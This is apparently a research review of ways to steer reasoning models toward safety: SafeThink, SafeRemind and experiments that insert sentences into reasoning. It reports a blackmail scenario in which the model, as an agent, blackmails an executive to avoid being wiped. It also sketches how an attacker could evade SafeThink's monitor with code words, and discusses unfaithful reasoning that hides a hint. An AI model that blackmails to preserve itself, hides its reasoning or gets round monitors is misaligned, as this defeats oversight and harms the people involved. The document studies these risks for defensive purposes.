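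FLAS still has the highest scores and works from a description of a new concept without further training, which the simpler method can't do. But its network has about 98 million trainable parameters for the 2B model, and it began to outperform prompting only once the number of training concepts reached a point somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

### Steps that are not reasoning steps

These methods make all their successive corrections while the model computes a single token. A-LQR treats each layer as a step, and FLAS takes its steps between one layer and the next. In the weekday task, each point on the path is a separate run of the model. None of the experiments steered a long chain of thought.

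A-LQR comes closest to following a text as it develops, because it measures the activation again for every new token. A push that changes an earlier token therefore affects later measurements. But the matrices K_k are computed without taking future tokens into account. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the random choice of tokens as a disturbance. The target also stays the same throughout the answer, so it can keep the text from becoming toxic at any point but contains no information about which step of an argument should come next.

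The robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares a measured quantity, such as height, with a target, such as twice the initial height, and uses the difference to adjust the steering coefficients in real time. Controlling a reasoning model this way would require an equally reliable measure of whether its argument is on course, and the error classifiers in the mathematics experiments were much less reliable.

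The results weaken the case for adding a single direction everywhere at a constant strength, and A-LQR and FLAS give the conditioning claim some support. The results don't test the path claim, because a method can adapt its steering to each activation without following the reasoning from step to step.

### Whether refusal or honesty has a similar curve

Weekdays suit curved steering unusually well because they have a known order and the model's next token shows which day its activations represent. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their experiments covered only the next token, not longer answers, and that refusal and sycophancy remain untested. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove the need for labelled averages or a known order when finding curved paths, but they tested the method on arithmetic tasks.

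A curved path would probably add little when steering refusals of harmful requests, because researchers usually want the model either to refuse or not, and a straight path can reach the same endpoint. Wang and colleagues needed only one direction to control these refusals, but even with five they could not reliably control refusals that the prompt told the model to make. A circle fits in two dimensions, so this failure doesn't suggest a simple loop. The directions computed from harmful requests also had little effect on the prompted refusals, so the two kinds of refusal may not have the same geometry.

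Honesty is a better candidate because it comes in degrees. A model asked about its own mistake can disclose all of it, mention it vaguely, avoid the subject or deny it. These degrees have an order with two ends, as ages do, and straight-line distances matched the outputs worst for ages. If honesty lies on a curve, the best fixed push towards it in Herbster and colleagues' experiments was long enough to leave that curve, which might explain the push's side effects. But a push that long could also do damage if honesty lay on a straight line.

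To tell these apart, researchers could collect answers at each degree of disclosure and check whether their average activations lie near the straight line between full disclosure and denial. They could then steer to the midpoint of that line and to the midpoint of a fitted curve. If the geometry resembles that of the weekdays, steering to the curve's midpoint should produce partial disclosure, while steering to the line's midpoint should produce text the model would not normally write. Disclosure can take several sentences, so researchers would have to judge whole answers instead of single tokens.

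## Changing unsafe reasoning through its text

A researcher can also steer a reasoning model by changing what it has written. If x is the prompt and z₁, z₂ and so on are the steps of the reasoning, the model writes step t with probability

p(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1})

Each reasoning step depends on all the steps before it, so an inserted sentence can influence everything the model writes afterwards. In the refusal study, the reused reasoning influenced the model's output through its text, with no vector applied to the model that received it.

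### How SafeThink works

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a defence for models that reason about text and images. Training a model to reason this way can make it less safe. On Hades, a set of harmful requests paired with images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against the base model Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

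SafeThink checks the reasoning as the model writes it:

1. The model proposes the next step.
2. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, scores the reasoning up to and including that step on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays.
4. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples three new candidates for the step.

The phrase is always the same, and only its use depends on the state of the reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues chose it in advance. GPT-4 read samples of unsafe reasoning and suggested corrections of one to five words, which the researchers compared on two measures. One was how often the next step became safe. The other was how much the phrase changed the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

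D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. Phrases that did not mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", left the scores below the threshold.

Resampling without the phrase also failed. On Hades, the researchers sampled up to 20 candidates for a step and kept the highest-scoring one, which still fell below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough to reach it. The model can therefore write a safe next step, but under these attacks it almost never does so without the phrase.

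### Harmful responses and mathematics scores

Ghosal and colleagues tested six open models on four sets of attacks. On JailbreakV-28K, which combines adversarial text with images, the attack success rate for LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. The rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision on Hades, and from 59.64% to 2.84% for Vision-R1 on MM-SafetyBench. On FigStep, which hides the request in an image of text, it fell from 49.2% to 4.4% for OpenVLThinker.

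The model answered each request three times, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the reasoning or the answer of even one attempt.

The table gives averages for five of the models. MathVista is a set of mathematics problems that involve images.

| Defence | Successful attacks | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Empty reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
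| Very short reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| "Let's think about safety first" at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took about 7 to 9 seconds without it.

The comparison with the opening phrase seems to favour conditioning on the state, but the methods differ in more than timing. SafeThink also uses different words, can insert them repeatedly and discards unsafe steps. A closer control would insert "Wait, think safely" at each of the first three steps, whatever the score.

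### What the first few steps show

To find out how long the monitoring has to continue, Ghosal and colleagues let SafeThink intervene only during the first m steps. In all three pairs of model and attack set they tested, the attack success rate dropped steeply and was low by m = 3, often by m = 2.

This is evidence against the path claim for these attacks, because the later reasoning mostly stayed safe without correction. As with the first-phase pushes in mathematics, most of the benefit came early. One intervention may still not be enough, since SafeThink can insert its phrase at each of the three steps. In a printed example, a user asks how to hide a malicious payload in a file. After the first insertion, the model suggests that the image might be a metaphor for hiding the payload. It declines only after the second insertion.

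The test also can't show that intervening early works better than intervening late, because monitoring always began at the first step. The measure of success favours early intervention as well, since an attack still counts as successful if the model writes harmful instructions in its second step and SafeThink turns it towards refusal in the fifth.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that a short period of steering preserves ability because the total change in the model's behaviour is at most the sum of the changes at the steered steps. This bound is doubtful because, in the printed examples, the phrase stays in the reasoning and can change later steps. This effect on later steps is probably part of why the method works.

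### The scoring model and the attacks

SafeThink can react only to what its scoring model detects. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they repeated two of the tests with another safety model, Qwen-Guard-3. The attack success rate for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K was 4.82%, close to the original 5.74%, and the rate for every model stayed below 7% on Hades. The result therefore doesn't depend on one scorer. But both scorers classify text as harmful, so they may miss the same kinds of harmful text.

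Even on ordinary attacks, a response with a passing score may be unsafe. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 500 attack prompts and compared Llama-Guard-3's scores with GPT-4's judgements. Of the responses that scored above the threshold, GPT-4 judged only about 90% to be safe. Raising the threshold to 0.3 improved safety a little but lowered R1-Onevision's MathVista accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, presumably because the monitor interrupted harmless reasoning.

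A larger gap is that the four sets contain only prepared attacks, none designed to get around SafeThink's monitor or inserted phrase. An attacker who knew about the defence could ask the model to reason in innocent-sounding code words, or tell it that "think safely" means avoiding mistakes in the recipe. The researchers also chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four sets, so its success on unfamiliar attacks is less certain. The low rates show that SafeThink stops known attacks, but not that it would withstand someone trying to get past it.

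MathVista doesn't measure whether SafeThink makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A similar method suggests that this cost could be substantial.

### A reminder triggered by confidence

Kim and colleagues also insert safety reminders into the reasoning, but their method, SafeRemind, requires no safety model. At the end of each line, it measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities and inserts a reminder if the entropy is below 0.5, which means the model is confident about the next token. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues instead steered when entropy was high.

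Kim and colleagues used a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to compare this trigger with reminders at fixed places. They measured safety on JailbreakBench and refusals on the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Reminder | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
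| Always, in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning when entropy is low | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Fixed reminders produced the safest answers in two of the three positions, so the trigger's main advantage is that it preserves mathematical ability. It doesn't clearly improve the trade-off between safety and mistaken refusals. With up to four triggered reminders instead of one, 97.0% of answers to harmful requests were safe and the model refused 24.4% of harmless requests, about the same as with a fixed reminder in the answer.

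Low entropy is also a poor predictor of harmful passages, since entropy averaged 1.45 before harmful passages and 1.48 before safe ones. Kim and colleagues chose low entropy as the trigger because entropy was lowest, at 1.30, before passages in which the model questioned itself. Testing reminders at randomly chosen lines would show whether the entropy matters or whether one reminder at almost any point would be enough.

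SafeRemind also kept at least 88% of answers safe under four attacks, but most of these were weak tests. According to the same automatic judge, the undefended model gave safer answers under three of the attacks than it gave to plain harmful requests. Only AutoDAN lowered its share of safe answers, from 53% to 44%.

### Measuring the effect of one sentence

SafeThink and SafeRemind show that inserted text can redirect reasoning, but they don't show which sentences in ordinary reasoning matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studies this in a scenario where a model may resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair.

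The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. They cut each chain before every sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations from each cut. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Their basic measure, counterfactual importance, is the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the original sentence is present and the distribution when the model writes something different in its place. Suppose the model either blackmails or doesn't, and it blackmails 80% of the time after the original sentence. If it blackmails 40% of the time after a different sentence, the importance is 0.38. If it instead blackmails 78% of the time, the importance is 0.001.

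The measure ignores new sentences that mean roughly the same as the old one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains that the preceding text sometimes tightly constrains what comes next, so the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. These repeats don't show what would happen if the content were missing.

A removed idea can also return later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure its resilience, the number of times they have to remove it before it stays away. Suppose they remove the plan to threaten Kyle and it returns four sentences later. They resample from there, it returns once more, and after another resampling it is gone, so its resilience is 2. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the content never returns.

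By this second measure, sentences that formed a plan had the largest effects. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, this would be a change of two or three percentage points from 80%.

The second measure may exaggerate the importance of plans. Continuations that don't end in blackmail are less likely to repeat the plan, so keeping only continuations without the plan favours those that end differently. Resampling each time the plan returns reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The same bias makes the result for self-preservation more convincing. If continuations that end in blackmail tended to mention survival again, excluding those mentions would make statements about self-preservation look more important, yet these statements still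 had almost no effect.

The models may still have had a drive to preserve themselves despite this result. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt whatever happens to the sentence, and a motive may affect the model without appearing in words. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding for the same reason.

### Sentences the model could have written

The researchers then tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern, a pause or a similar thought. Some were off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. These were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run. The others were on-policy: the researchers had the model continue from the text so far and kept the sentences with the intended meaning.

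Off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while on-policy sentences often reduced it substantially, sometimes by 100%. The researchers found the same pattern in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and when they chose the positions at random.

On-policy and off-policy sentences were much more alike in their immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 67% of on-policy sentences and 62% to 65% of off-policy ones. A change of plan isn't always an improvement. In one example, after a handwritten question about whether this was really the right approach, the model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered exposing his affair instead.

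The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed the plan in 65% of cases and on-policy sentences in 55%. On-policy sentences also more often had no immediate effect, in 32% of cases compared with 9%.

### Whether selection explains the difference

All the candidate sentences continue the same text, so the model's activations are the same before it writes any of them, and the candidates differ only because the model samples words at random. This answers the simplest form of the objection that choosing sentences by their meaning might select runs in which the model was already turning away from blackmail. If a researcher typed an on-policy sentence into the same place by hand, the later text would have the same probabilities as if the model had written it.

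Selecting sentences can still affect the result through their wording. Suppose that at one point in its reasoning, the model writes a vague doubt ("I'm not sure") 10% of the time and a specific one ("A threat could backfire, so I should write to the board") another 10%. It then blackmails in 70% of cases after the vague doubt and 10% after the specific one. If a filter accepts both as doubt, the average blackmail rate is 40%, compared with 70% after a handwritten "I'm not sure". The on-policy sentences look 30 points better only because half of them already contain a new plan.

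The paper's examples suggest that this happened at least occasionally. Its sentences expressing a pause include "Wait, let me think about this more carefully" and "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess". The second proposes an action, and the order of the examples suggests that it was the on-policy one. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of origin, researchers could write foreign sentences that are as specific as the on-policy ones and have independent raters match the two.

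Macar and colleagues also describe the on-policy sentences as replacements and the foreign ones as insertions. If the original sentence stayed in place before a foreign one, some of the difference in effect comes from removing the original. Resampling without filtering for meaning would show how much.

The researchers also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still worked less well than on-policy ones, which makes it less likely that foreign sentences fail only because they are improbable. Fit with the context and specific content both remain possible explanations.

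### Why foreign sentences fade

In a 2026 presentation, Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it as "not me" or "not relevant". Recognition of foreign text is probably the weaker explanation. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four large open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. The models detected edits no better than chance unless they were warned, and even then they did only modestly better and were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

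Text can also lose its influence without the model recognising it as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to state simple preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning for the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the text as foreign when asked. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognised the insertion, while conflict with their usual preference mainly affected whether they returned to that preference.

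SafeThink's phrase is also foreign text, but it worked very well. Unlike the sentences in the blackmail experiment, it mentions safety explicitly. SafeThink also deletes the unsafe step and can intervene again if the next one is unsafe. The phrase was most useful when 20 ordinary samples contained no acceptable step, so on-policy selection would have failed. Foreign text may be necessary when the model almost never writes what is needed, but a single mild sentence can easily lose its effect.

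### A small bias that accumulates

The harmful intent in SafeThink's tests was in the request from the start, but Macar and colleagues also studied a less visible influence. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

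The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the biased reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. In the original chains, the word "Wait" was 30% less common with a hint than without one, so the hint seems to have reduced self-correction as well.

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent follow-up, found repeated questions in the original data and removed them. Across 28 distinct questions, the average rate for the 14B model rose from 30% when none of the chain was copied to 99% when all of it was. The 99% rate is unsurprising because the researchers selected chains that ended in the hinted answer.

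The follow-up also copied the 14B model's reasoning into a smaller model from another family, Qwen3-1.7B, and the rate rose from 31% to 77%. Long reasoning from another model can therefore influence a model's answers even if single sentences do not. Correct reasoning from the 14B model had a similar effect, shifting Qwen3 toward correct answers. Reasoning that contradicted the answer Qwen3 already favoured mostly failed to change it, whether that answer was right or wrong.

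Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the name on each CV. In a regression, the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names associated with Black women and those associated with White men. Each kind usually changed the chance of an interview by only a few percentage points. The regression can't establish that the sentences caused the difference, but its results are consistent with a bias that works through many small choices.

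To see what this implies for early correction, suppose a model reasons in 101 steps, each supporting answer A or B, and gives the answer that most steps support. Without a hint, each step has a 50% chance of supporting A. A hint raises that to 55%.

| Steps affected by the hint | Chance of answering A |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| All 101 | 84% |
| All except the first 10 | 82% |
| All except the first 50 | 69% |

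Correcting the first ten steps barely helps, because the hint continues to affect the other 91. In SafeThink's tests, a few early corrections were enough, because later steps mostly followed from earlier ones. This example leaves out any influence of one step on the next, but real reasoning can combine both patterns.

A monitor that scores each step separately would also have trouble detecting this kind of bias. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier account of the hint experiment, reports informal tests in which other models looked for the flaw in the biased reasoning. Smaller models found nothing wrong, and even leading models often accepted the reasoning, although they could easily answer the questions on their own. A classifier based on word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65% to 75% accuracy, so the text as a whole contains some signal.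 The running sum of deviations that Sun and colleagues use could in principle detect such a gradual shift, but only with a reliable reference path.

The transplants removed the hint and kept the biased text, so they don't directly test early correction. Researchers could do the reverse by keeping the hint in the prompt, replacing the first part of the reasoning with text generated without the hint, and letting the model continue. If the hinted answer became common again, one early correction would not be enough while the hint remained. Repeating the correction or removing the hint might then help.
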